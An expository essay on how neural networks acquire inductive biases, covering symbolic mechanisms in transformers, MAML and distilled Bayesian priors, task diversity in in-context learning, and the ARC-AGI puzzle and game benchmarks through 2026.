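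These heads do roughly what Marcus thought a mind needs variables for, which supports his view that free generalisation takes something like variables. They developed through training, which counts against the view that a learner must have something like variables from the start. But the transformer's design may have made these heads easier to learn, because it compares tokens with one another and uses the same weights at every position. The experiment also covers only one relation, sameness, in two patterns.

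In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested whether the design matters. They trained small networks from scratch on the same patterns, then altered each network's internal activity as if A had been B, or the reverse. The *flip rate* is how often this change made the network give the answer that fits the other pattern.

| Network and training | Flip rate |
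|---|---|
| Transformer, 100 tokens, 2 patterns | 5% |
| Transformer, 100 tokens, 10 patterns | 95% |
| Transformer, 500 or more tokens, 2 patterns | close to 100% |
| Transformer with separate weights for each position, 10,000 tokens | 100% |
| Plain network without attention, 10,000 tokens | 100% |

Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not the architecture, is the main cause of these mechanisms. This fits Amodei's view that breadth of training matters most. Even networks trained on data with little variety developed the mechanisms if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

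In another test, some tokens appeared only as A during training and others only as B, and Li and Webb then swapped their roles. When every token was restricted to one role, networks trained with 100 different tokens failed, while those trained with 10,000 succeeded, including the plain networks. So a network trained with enough different words can use a familiar word in a position where that word never appeared in training.

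This doesn't quite refute Marcus's claim about the thousandth word. Every token in these experiments had been a correct answer at some point in training, whereas Marcus's "blicket" never had. The plain network also used the same list of numbers for a token at every position in the input and as an answer. In Marcus's network, each word had its own units, and training one output did not train the others.

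The flip rate is also an imperfect measure. It fell from 98% to almost 0 as more tokens appeared in only one role in training, yet networks with large vocabularies still handled the swapped tokens well. These networks may have represented A and B in a way that the flip rate doesn't detect. The small transformers also reproduced only the first stage of what Yang and colleagues found. They recorded A and B as Llama did, but applied the pattern by a different method.

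### Testing newer models

In 2023, language models were still unreliable at learning an invented language. Lake and Baroni gave GPT-4 the same 14 study examples and 10 queries they had given people. It got 58% right when the examples and queries ran from shortest to longest, and 14% when they came in random order. Adding practice languages to the prompt did not help.

Models have improved so much since then that these scores don't indicate how current models would perform. A high score on SCAN might only reflect contamination, because its commands and answers have been public for years. Newly invented languages avoid that problem, and Lake and Baroni's program can generate any number of them. A harder test would use longer answers and kinds of rule that no published example contains, because their own network failed on those cases.

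## Giving a network a prior by training it on many tasks

Lake and Baroni's network was trained on invented languages until it could learn a new one from its prompt, with its weights fixed. Another kind of meta-learning lets the weights change on each new task and uses training on earlier tasks to set their starting values. Some researchers call these starting values a *prior*. In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses a learner's inductive bias as the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. The learner multiplies this probability by how well the hypothesis predicts the data, so a hypothesis with a high prior needs less evidence.

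### Two loops

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the method, usually called MAML. It works with any model that learns by gradient descent. An inner loop starts from shared weights θ and takes one or a few steps on a single task *i*:

θ<sub>i</sub>′ = θ − α∇*L*<sub>i</sub>(θ)

*L*<sub>i</sub> is the error on the task, ∇ gives its slope with respect to each weight, and α is the size of the step. An outer loop then measures the error of the adapted weights on further examples from the same task, adds up these errors over several tasks, and adjusts the starting point:

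θ ← θ − β∇<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> *L*<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub>′)

The outer loop measures the error after learning but updates the weights the network had before learning. The program then discards the adapted weights and draws new tasks.

A network with one weight, θ, shows what this does. It outputs θ*x* for an input *x*. In task A, the input 1 should give 2, so the right weight is 2. In task B, the input 2 should give 24, so the right weight is 12. The errors are (θ − 2)² and (2θ − 24)². Here α is 0.1, and each task uses the same example for learning and testing.

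| Starting weight | Total error before learning | Weight after one step on A | Weight after one step on B | Total error after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 260 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 12.8 |

Ordinary training on both tasks at once would settle on 10, which has the lowest total error without further learning. MAML settles on 4. One step on B covers 80% of the distance to the right weight, while one step on A covers only 20%, so it is better to start near A. From a start of 10, the outer-loop slope is 9.6. With β at 0.1, the first outer update moves the start to 9.04, and further updates bring it down to 4.

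Finn and colleagues tested the method on sine waves of different heights and phases, with inputs between −5 and 5. After training on many of these waves, a small ReLU network could fit a new one from five points. Even when all five points lay in one half of the range, it predicted the other half roughly correctly. An identical network trained on all the waves together could not do this, because different waves give different outputs for the same input and it had no way to tell which wave a point came from.

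Training on many tasks taught the network to assume that the function is a sine wave, which it could never have learned from one stretch of data. But the waves in those tasks differed only in height and phase, and the tasks covered the whole range of inputs. There is no reason to expect the network to predict the wave correctly outside that range, for example at an input of 20, where a ReLU network continues in a straight line.

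### Why a starting point can act as a prior

In the example with one weight, the weight after *k* steps is an average of two numbers:

θ<sub>k</sub> = (1 − *r*<sup>k</sup>)·*c* + *r*<sup>k</sup>·θ

Here *c* is the weight that fits the data perfectly, θ is the starting weight, and *r* is the share of the distance left after each step (0.8 for task A). A Bayesian learner whose prior is a bell curve centred on θ also arrives at an average of the two:

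estimate = (τ²*c* + *s*²θ) / (τ² + *s*²)

The variance τ² measures how wide the prior is, and *s*² measures how uncertain the data are. The formulas agree when τ²/*s*² equals (1 − *r*<sup>k</sup>)/*r*<sup>k</sup>. For task A, this ratio is 0.25 after one step and about 8.3 after ten, so taking more steps is like having a weaker prior.

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) showed that this match is exact for linear regression with any number of weights. A few steps of gradient descent balance fitting the data against staying close to the starting weights, as a Bayesian learner balances the data against the prior. The outer loop then amounts to empirical Bayes, a statistical method that estimates a prior from many related problems.

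The match is looser for other networks. Stopping training early still keeps the weights near their starting values, but nobody can write down the prior this implies. Even in the linear case, the width of the prior depends on the number of training steps, so its influence fades with more training on the same data, whereas a real prior loses influence only as more data arrive.

### Distilling a prior over languages

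In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used MAML to give a network a prior they had chosen. They worked with *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the language "one or more copies of AB" contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. If A stands for a preposition and B for a noun phrase, this rule covers English phrases like "under the vase on the table in the library". Yang and Piantadosi had already built a Bayesian model that could learn such languages from very few strings.

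The method has three steps:

1. McCoy and Griffiths wrote a program that invents languages by combining a few operations, such as joining, repeating and nesting strings, or keeping two parts of a string matched. The program produces languages with short definitions more often than languages with long ones. These probabilities are the prior.
2. They drew 25,000 languages from the program, with sample strings from each.
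3. They ran MAML on a recurrent network that had to predict the next symbol in each string.

McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, none of which it had practised on. The network with the distilled prior needed about as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach the same score, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. Not counting practice, the network with the prior took between 10 milliseconds and 5 minutes per language, compared with between 1 minute and 7 days for the Bayesian model. The network did learn the content of the prior, because when McCoy and Griffiths removed repetition from the program and trained new networks, these did much worse on languages that need repetition.

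English was a harder test, because practice had used at most ten symbols and the English data had a vocabulary of 17,096 words. The data were 8.6 million words spoken by parents to children, far too many for the Bayesian model. McCoy and Griffiths measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between, so lower is better. Perplexity was 19.66 with the distilled prior and 19.75 without it, an improvement of about half a percent.

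A prior should matter more when data are scarce. In a preprint, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reported that a small network trained on a thirty-second of the data had a perplexity of 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it. The prior also helped with sentences that stack phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without these sentences, the advantage disappeared on one grammar test and almost disappeared on another. McCoy and Griffiths conclude that the effects of a distilled prior are predictable within the family of tasks the network practised and less so outside it.

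### Whether the network really has a prior

Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, argue that it does not. When the network learns a new language, it is trained only to predict the strings, and nothing in that training favours simple languages. McCoy and Griffiths also stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data when there were 10 or 100 strings. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55 passes, the network's predictions for unseen strings got worse, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training. This is the fading we would expect from the one-weight example.

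They also object that the score covers only the 25 most probable strings. Well and colleagues tested one of the networks on strings of *n* As followed by *n* Bs, which require the learner to count.

| Training strings | Largest *n* in training | Score on the 25 most probable strings | Largest *n* at which the network ended the string correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
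| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

The Bayesian model found the rule, which works for any *n*. The network trained on 1,000 strings counted to more than twice the largest *n* in its data and then failed. Only about one string in five million in this language has an *n* above 38, so the failure hardly affects the average error, but it shows that the network had learned something other than the rule. More data did not reliably help the network count further.

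Practice still made the network learn common strings from far fewer examples, but these objections affect how that finding should be explained. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) also experimented with formal languages and found that their networks had not acquired a preference for simple ones. They think practice gives a network useful mechanisms instead. Griffiths et al. (2024) argue that Bayesian models and neural networks describe thinking at different levels, so a network could behave as if it had a prior without storing one. This is a fair defence of the word "prior" where the network does behave that way, but in the counting test it does so only up to a point.

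### Innate or learned

McCoy and Griffiths's network is better prepared to learn some languages than others before it sees any strings from a new language. Nativists believe the same of newborn children. But the network acquired this bias by training on 25,000 earlier languages, as an empiricist would expect. Whether the bias counts as innate depends on how one distinguishes the innate from the learned.

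One could call a bias innate if the learner has it before its own experience begins. The network's bias is then learned if we count its experience from the random weights, but innate if we count from the first test language. No fact about the network determines which starting point is right. Animals have a more natural starting point, but it may not be birth or hatching, since chicks might learn from activity in their own eyes while still in the egg.

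Another way is to go by subject matter, since nativists hold that the mind starts with structure for particular subjects. MAML itself is general. Finn and colleagues used it for sine waves, handwritten characters and simulated robots. The prior it produces can still be specific to one subject, but that does not make it innate, as the chess player's skill shows. It is also unclear how specific this bias is, because repetition and nesting occur in music as well as in language. Training the network on melodies would show whether the bias helps there too.

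The process that produced the bias seems a better guide to whether it is learned or innate. On this definition, a bias is learned if the learner acquired it by adjusting to evidence, and innate if it came about some other way, such as through natural selection or a designer's decision. The network's bias then counts as learned, but McCoy and Griffiths decided what it would be. They could have built in a preference for repetition directly, but instead they wrote a program to generate examples from which a network would learn it.

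Copying causes a further difficulty. McCoy and Griffiths published their trained networks, so anyone can start a new project from the same weights. The copy inherits the bias that the original learned from the practice languages, though the copy itself was never trained on them.

The answer therefore depends on which learner the question is about. In the debate over human concepts, it is the individual child. If children began life with a bias like this one, and the bias was specific to language, nativists would be right about children, even if some earlier process of learning had produced the bias. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, another comment on the experiment, likewise compares the distilled prior to a Universal Grammar, the innate knowledge of language that some linguists attribute to children, but argues that the simulations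 do not show that such a prior makes English quick to learn. McCoy and Griffiths use meta-learning only as a tool for building a learner with a chosen bias, and do not claim that people get their biases from it.

### Evolution as an outer loop

If a child inherits a bias, evolution is the obvious candidate for its source. Each animal's life would be one run of the inner loop, and evolution would be the outer loop, which improves the starting point over many generations. Amodei similarly placed the training of language models somewhere between evolution and a single lifetime.

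Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that animals are born with highly structured brains and that most of their behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning. The human genome can't list every connection in the brain, because it has about 3 billion letters and the brain is thought to have around 100 trillion connections. Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck* and concludes that the genome has to hold a compressed description of the wiring.

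MAML has no such bottleneck, since it passes on every weight of the starting network exactly. A genome has to use short rules that each apply to many connections. This limits how detailed innate knowledge can be, but a short rule could still build a circuit for one subject, such as faces. The bottleneck therefore does not favour general faculties over specialised ones.

The comparison with evolution also fails because the two processes make improvements differently. MAML calculates how a small change in each starting weight would affect the result of learning. Evolution relies instead on genes varying and some variants leaving more descendants. MAML also optimizes only performance after learning, whereas evolution selects for survival throughout life, including the period before an animal has had time to learn. An animal may therefore inherit a finished behaviour where MAML would produce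 only a readiness to learn it. MAML's success shows that an outer process can supply useful biases, but it is poor evidence about which biases evolution supplied.

### How many tasks are enough

A learned prior suits the tasks the network was trained on. Those tasks come from some distribution, and a new task may lie inside or outside it, just as a new example may lie inside or outside the distribution of training examples.

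In theory, a network should have trouble even with a new task that falls within the range of its training tasks. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* considers a network that learns to predict sequences from many sources, such as coins with different biases. The network predicts best by using its prompt to infer the source, as a Bayesian learner would, with the training tasks as its prior. Suppose the training includes only fair coins and two-headed coins. A single tail rules out the two-headed coin, so the ideal network will give heads a probability of one half from then on, even if the coin is a new one that lands heads nine times in ten.

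*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers are limited in this way. Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers, which the transformer had to infer from up to 16 noisy examples in its prompt. The researchers varied how many different lists the transformer was trained on, then tested it on new ones.

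With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the ideal network in the coin example. It did very well on practised tasks and badly on new ones, because it treated each new task as a blend of old ones. With more tasks, it began to do better on new tasks than a learner that only blends old ones could. The effect of longer training changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, longer training on the same tasks made the transformer rely more on the practised tasks, while above it, longer training brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, a standard method that considers every possible list of hidden numbers. With 32 hidden numbers instead of eight, the threshold was only about four times as high, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of hidden numbers.

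Above the threshold, the transformer did not memorise the practised tasks, even though doing so would have reduced its training error further. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller version for four times as long and found the same threshold, so they doubt that too little training explains the result.

Later theory suggests that it may have. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) analysed the same problem for kernel regression, a simpler method that compares cases by a fixed measure of similarity. With only 16 practice tasks, this learner first finds the average task, then comes close to the general solution, and with far more data falls back on the 16 tasks it practised. On this account, the general solution is a simplified version of the memorised one, and a learner generalises because it has not finished learning. The two findings are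 compatible if memorising tens of thousands of tasks takes much more training than anyone has tried. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) predict the same order for a simple model of texts on different topics. The solution that works for new topics is available early, and the specialised one needs much more data.

Turnbull and Simon also delayed memorisation in transformers without adding tasks, by making the overall distribution of the practice tasks closer to a bell curve. They conclude that this closeness matters more than the number of tasks.

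### Tasks from outside the practised range

In these experiments, all the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left part of the range out of training. Their tasks were directions in a ten-dimensional space, and they trained a transformer only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Once this angle reached about 120 degrees, the transformer did equally well on every direction, including those opposite the fixed one. A Bayesian learner whose prior covered only the training region could not have done this, because it would give the missing directions a probability of zero.

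In ten dimensions, however, a region of 120 degrees already contains about 94% of all directions, and each missing direction is the exact opposite of a practised one. The result is more impressive at 45 degrees, where the region contains less than 1% of directions and the transformer already had some success outside it. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning (2026)* supports the general finding with a mathematical analysis in which varied practice lets a learner handle tasks that had no chance of appearing in training. In Goddard and colleagues' main experiment, though, every task was linear, so the transformer only had to learn one method that works for all of them.

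*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) tested transformers on functions that none of their learned methods fit. One transformer was trained on straight lines and on cosine waves. Given a few points from either, it identified which kind of function they came from and predicted further values well. When the points came from the sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were erratic, unless one of the two contributed so little that the other alone was a good approximation. It also failed on waves with frequencies far from those in its training data.

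A line plus a wave is a new combination of familiar parts, the middle grade of novelty. The transformer had been trained on lines and on waves but never on sums of the two, whereas Lake and Baroni's network had been trained to combine familiar parts.

### What is left to disagree about

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* accepts the nativist point that a network with random weights is a poor model of human thinking, because people start with many biases. It adds that training on text can give a network similar ones. Empiricists and nativists can agree that learners need such biases and that a network may get them from data, but still disagree about what a newborn child's biases contain.

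McCoy and Griffiths suggest a way to investigate this in their preprint. Researchers could distil general biases into some networks and language-specific biases into others, train them all on what children hear, and see which ones learn most like children. If a network with only general biases made the same mistakes as children, in the same order, there would be much less reason to think that children need language-specific ones. If only the networks with language-specific biases did so, nativists would have evidence they lack now. Neither result would show how children got their biases.

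For machines, the remaining disagreement is about how far a prior can extend to new kinds of task. Designers have to guess what kind of task will come next, whether they choose the practice tasks or write the prior by hand. Amodei's answer is to train on so many kinds of task that the network learns to handle others. The experiments above do not test this properly, because Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks within one family, and Yadlowsky and colleagues combined only two families at a time. A direct test would train networks on ten families of functions, then a hundred, then a thousand, and measure each time how well they handle families left out of training.

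## Puzzles and games designed to be new: the ARC-AGI tests from 2019 to 2026

Researchers who want to test how a learner handles kinds of task it has never practised have to keep inventing new ones. Chollet began doing so in 2019 with a collection of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence). Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples.

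Chollet published the puzzles with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. Programmers can write expert knowledge of chess into a machine, or train it on millions of games, and either way it may play well and be unable to learn anything else. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up in 2024 to run the tests, summarises the paper's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills on unknown tasks. In a simplified form, Chollet's formula is the average, over a range of tasks, of

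(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the solver knew about the task at the start, and experience is what it gained from practice. If two people reach the same level of Spanish after a month's course, and one already spoke Italian, the other is the more efficient learner. Their exam results would not show this, so a tester has to know what each knew at the start.

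Chollet defines these terms by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain jobs. Nobody can calculate those lengths in general, so ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. Every solver gets the same few examples, and the puzzles need no knowledge beyond a short list of concepts that all people are supposed to share.

### One puzzle worked by hand

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. A puzzle has two or more pairs of grids, usually about three, and at least one test grid without its partner. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which a computer receives as numbers. The solver has two attempts at the missing grid. Here is a small puzzle of this kind, with 0 as the background.

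```
          Pair 1     Pair 2     Pair 3     Test

Input     2 2 0 0    2 0 0 2    5 0 0 0    7 7 0 0
          2 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    5 0 2 2    0 0 0 8
          0 0 0 3    2 0 0 0    0 0 0 2    0 8 8 8
          0 0 0 0    0 0 4 4    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0

Output    2 2 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0       ?
          2 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 2 2
          0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 2
          0 0 0 0    0 0 4 4    0 0 0 0
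```

Many rules fit the first pair, such as keeping the 2s, whatever touches the top left corner, or the colour that covers the most cells. The second pair rules out all three, because the 2s disappear even though one is in that corner and they outnumber the 4s three to two. "Delete single cells" fits both pairs, but in the third pair a block of two 5s disappears. "Keep the largest object" fits all three pairs, if an object is a connected group of cells of one colour. The answer is therefore the test grid with only the 8s left.

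Another rule fits all three pairs: keep the 4s if there are any, and otherwise keep the 2s. It would turn the test grid blank. People rarely consider this rule because they see shapes of different sizes instead of sixteen numbers. The test grid uses colours 7 and 8, which appear in none of the examples, so a learner that relied on colour numbers would be in the same position as Marcus's network when it received 0011. A solver that sees objects can treat the test grid as a new instance of a familiar kind.

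### What the puzzles can show about core knowledge

The puzzle illustrates that a solver needs priors, because the examples alone don't determine how to fill the blank grid. This is true of every learner and can be established without ARC-AGI.

A more specific claim is that the priors are core knowledge, the early systems that Spelke describes. Chollet and colleagues assume only such concepts, including objects, simple topology and elementary arithmetic. They build the puzzles around this assumption, but high scores cannot confirm that a solver uses the same concepts. A network might reach the right answers in some other way, and its mistakes would be better evidence of how it works.

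The most contentious claim is that designers must build core knowledge into a machine. A single system that learned its priors and solved the puzzles would refute this claim, but one system's failure would not prove it, because a later system might learn what the earlier one had not.

Chollet and colleagues do not make this last claim. They write that children typically acquire these concepts before the age of four, and that the 400 public training puzzles exist partly so that solvers can learn them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of the test, is hard to reconcile with this account because it describes the test as one of innate reasoning as opposed to acquired knowledge.

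### Program search and language models

In 2020 a competition for ARC-AGI solvers drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by *program search*. Its designers wrote a library of simple grid operations, and the computer tried sequences of them until one turned every example input into its output. With operations such as "split the grid into objects" and "keep the largest", it could solve the puzzle above in two steps. But the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. A library of 100 operations gives a million sequences of three steps and 10 billion of five.

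The priors in such a solver come from the people who wrote the library. Language models might have supplied more general priors, but they did badly. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet gives scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, although models had become much better at most other tasks by then. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper adds that base models, which answer without working on the problem first, still did poorly in March 2026. It concludes that they can only retrieve and interpolate between patterns in their training data. The scores fit that conclusion, though trouble reading pictures as lists of numbers may also have lowered them.

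### Adapting to the puzzle in front of the system

The scores rose when systems began to do more work on each puzzle after training. Program search is an early example of this test-time adaptation. Another is *test-time training*, which changes a network's weights for one puzzle. A typical version works as follows:

1. Start with a network that has already trained on many puzzles.
2. Set aside one of the new puzzle's example pairs as a practice question, and leave the others as its examples.
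3. Make more practice questions by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the whole puzzle.
4. Train the network briefly on these questions.
5. Have it answer the real test, then discard the changes to its weights.

The puzzle above has three pairs that can each be set aside, eight orientations, and 3,024 ways to give its four example colours new values, which together make 72,576 practice questions. These questions add the designer's assumption that a puzzle remains valid when someone turns it or changes its colours, but no new facts about the puzzle. This assumption excludes the rule about 4s and 2s, which fails as soon as the colours change.

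*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the hidden puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. A system based on test-time training reached 53.5%.

A system can also adapt without changing its weights, by reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to do this, scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that no earlier GPT model had. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which made the format and the usual concepts familiar but did not reveal the answers to the test puzzles, since every puzzle has its own rule.

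These scores are hard to compare with people's. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but they were not chosen to be typical. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 workers recruited online averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on a harder public set. Almost every puzzle in the harder set was solved by at least one of the ten workers who tried it. The claim that humans can solve all the puzzles is therefore true only of people collectively, since most individuals fail some of them.

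In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as the first version but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the first version. The table shows scores on both versions over time. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

| Year | Version | System and method | Score |
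|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Program search | about 20% |
| 2024 | 1 | GPT-4o, a base language model | 5% |
| 2024 | 1 | Test-time training | 53.5% |
| 2024 | 1 | o3, long reasoning | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| 2025 | 2 | NVARC, artificial puzzles and test-time training | 24% |
| 2025 | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro, with software that had it revise its answers | 54% |
| 2026 | 2 | Yi-Chia Chen's system | 91.25% |

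NVARC won the 2025 competition with a fairly small model that cost 20 cents per puzzle, while the revised answers from Gemini 3 Pro cost $31 each. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues judged that engineering was the main obstacle to reaching the competition's target of 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed that target within the year, and attributes the year's gains on the tests to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. Chen's system won the Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The winning systems can run without an internet connection, so they do not depend on sending the puzzles to a large commercial model.

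### Practising on millions of similar puzzles

Nobody outside the foundation had seen the hidden puzzles, and each was different from the public ones. Chollet had expected this to prevent memorisation. The foundation now thinks developers can get round it by having a model invent and solve puzzles of the same type, checking the solutions automatically, and training on the successful reasoning. Repeating this produces millions of puzzles, so almost any hidden puzzle closely resembles some in the training data.

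The foundation believes that this has happened with the leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. Its main evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a grid of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours.

This shows that Gemini 3 had been exposed to ARC-AGI material, which is unsurprising because the public puzzles have been online since 2019, but not that Google trained it on millions of similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much such training helped. The evidence of such training is clearer for some of the competition's entrants, such as NVARC, which used artificial puzzles heavily.

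Dense practice is a less direct form of contamination than having a copy of the test in the training data. The model still has to find the rule of each new puzzle, but that rule is now likely to resemble some it has practised. The transformers studied by Raventós and colleagues similarly handled new tasks well after training on tens of thousands from the same family. By Chollet's formula, the same score then indicates less intelligence, because generalising is less difficult and the solver has had more experience.

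### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A model's whole prompt is a few sentences saying that it is playing a game and should win, and how to submit a move.

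The designers allowed themselves only four kinds of prior knowledge:

- objects that persist, move, collide and hide one another
- simple geometry, such as symmetry, holes, and inside and outside
- everyday physics, such as gravity and bouncing
- agents that pursue goals

The designers left letters, digits, pictures of real things, and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. To keep the games distinct, they checked whether one program could play two of them and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the two games were probably too similar.

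They also tried to prevent dense practice. Only 25 games are public, and these are easier than the 110 hidden ones, which use a wider range of mechanics with little overlap. Training on imitations of the public games should therefore help less than it did with the puzzles, but it could still help because a developer can generate games from the same four kinds of knowledge.

The score depends on how many actions the solver needs compared with people. For each level it completes, it gets

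(median person's actions / solver's actions)²

up to a maximum of 115%. A solver that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, with level 1 weighted by 1, level 2 by 2 and so on. Suppose a solver completes four levels of a six-level game:

| Level and weight | Median person's actions | Solver's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
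|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 115% (the maximum) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | – | not completed | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | – | not completed | 0% | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.61 and the weights to 21, so the game score is about 31%. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/21 here, or about 48%. The final result is the average score over all games.

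At first the foundation compared solvers with the second-best person on each level and set the maximum at 100%. It changed both rules within weeks of the launch. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an early blind choice could prevent a player from finishing in the fewest possible moves, so the second-best score partly reflected luck. The baseline can matter a good deal on a single level. If the second-best person needs 20 actions and the median person 30, a solver that needs 40 gets 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one. Overall, the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

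Around ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games again means only that some people can solve each game. In the 342 recorded attempts at the public games, people finished 145 times, or 42%. They also drew on more than core knowledge, since most adults have presumably played video games and know that levels get harder and that keys usually move something.

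### New games mistaken for old ones

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. To find out why models did so badly, the foundation studied 160 records of two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, playing the public games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

The most frequent failure was to identify what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In one game, Opus identified within six moves that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined them to copy the target picture.

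Models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea. The models applied a concept too readily to a case it didn't fit, much as the video networks of Kang and colleagues imitated the closest training example. A person might also think of Breakout at first, but would probably drop the idea when no ball appeared.

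In the third kind of failure, a model completed a level without understanding it. Opus won the first level of one game in 37 actions, acting as if a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

### How much the test setup mattered

By July 2026 the highest official score was 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a game. After every move, the foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and short notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When the saved history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part of that too.

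OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the model's reasoning and the other to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. Forgetting may also explain some of the earlier failures, since a model that loses its reasoning will find it hard to apply what it learned on one level to the next.

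The foundation now reports results for both setups. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long records as the developer intended. Neither harness includes a game's rules or instructions for winning. The table gives the main scores on hidden games. Scores up to September come from the foundation's papers and web pages, and those for December come from Faisal's report.

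| Model and month in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Open competition entries also improved. Tufa Labs won a preview contest in 2025 with a score of 12.58%, using a network that learned which actions would change the picture and then relied largely on trial and error. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%.

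ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score at six levels of reasoning effort. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, and were at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, even with effort set to none. The gap seems to come mostly from whether Astra could remember its earlier thoughts. Memory alone would not have raised its score to 99.9% if it had been unable to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

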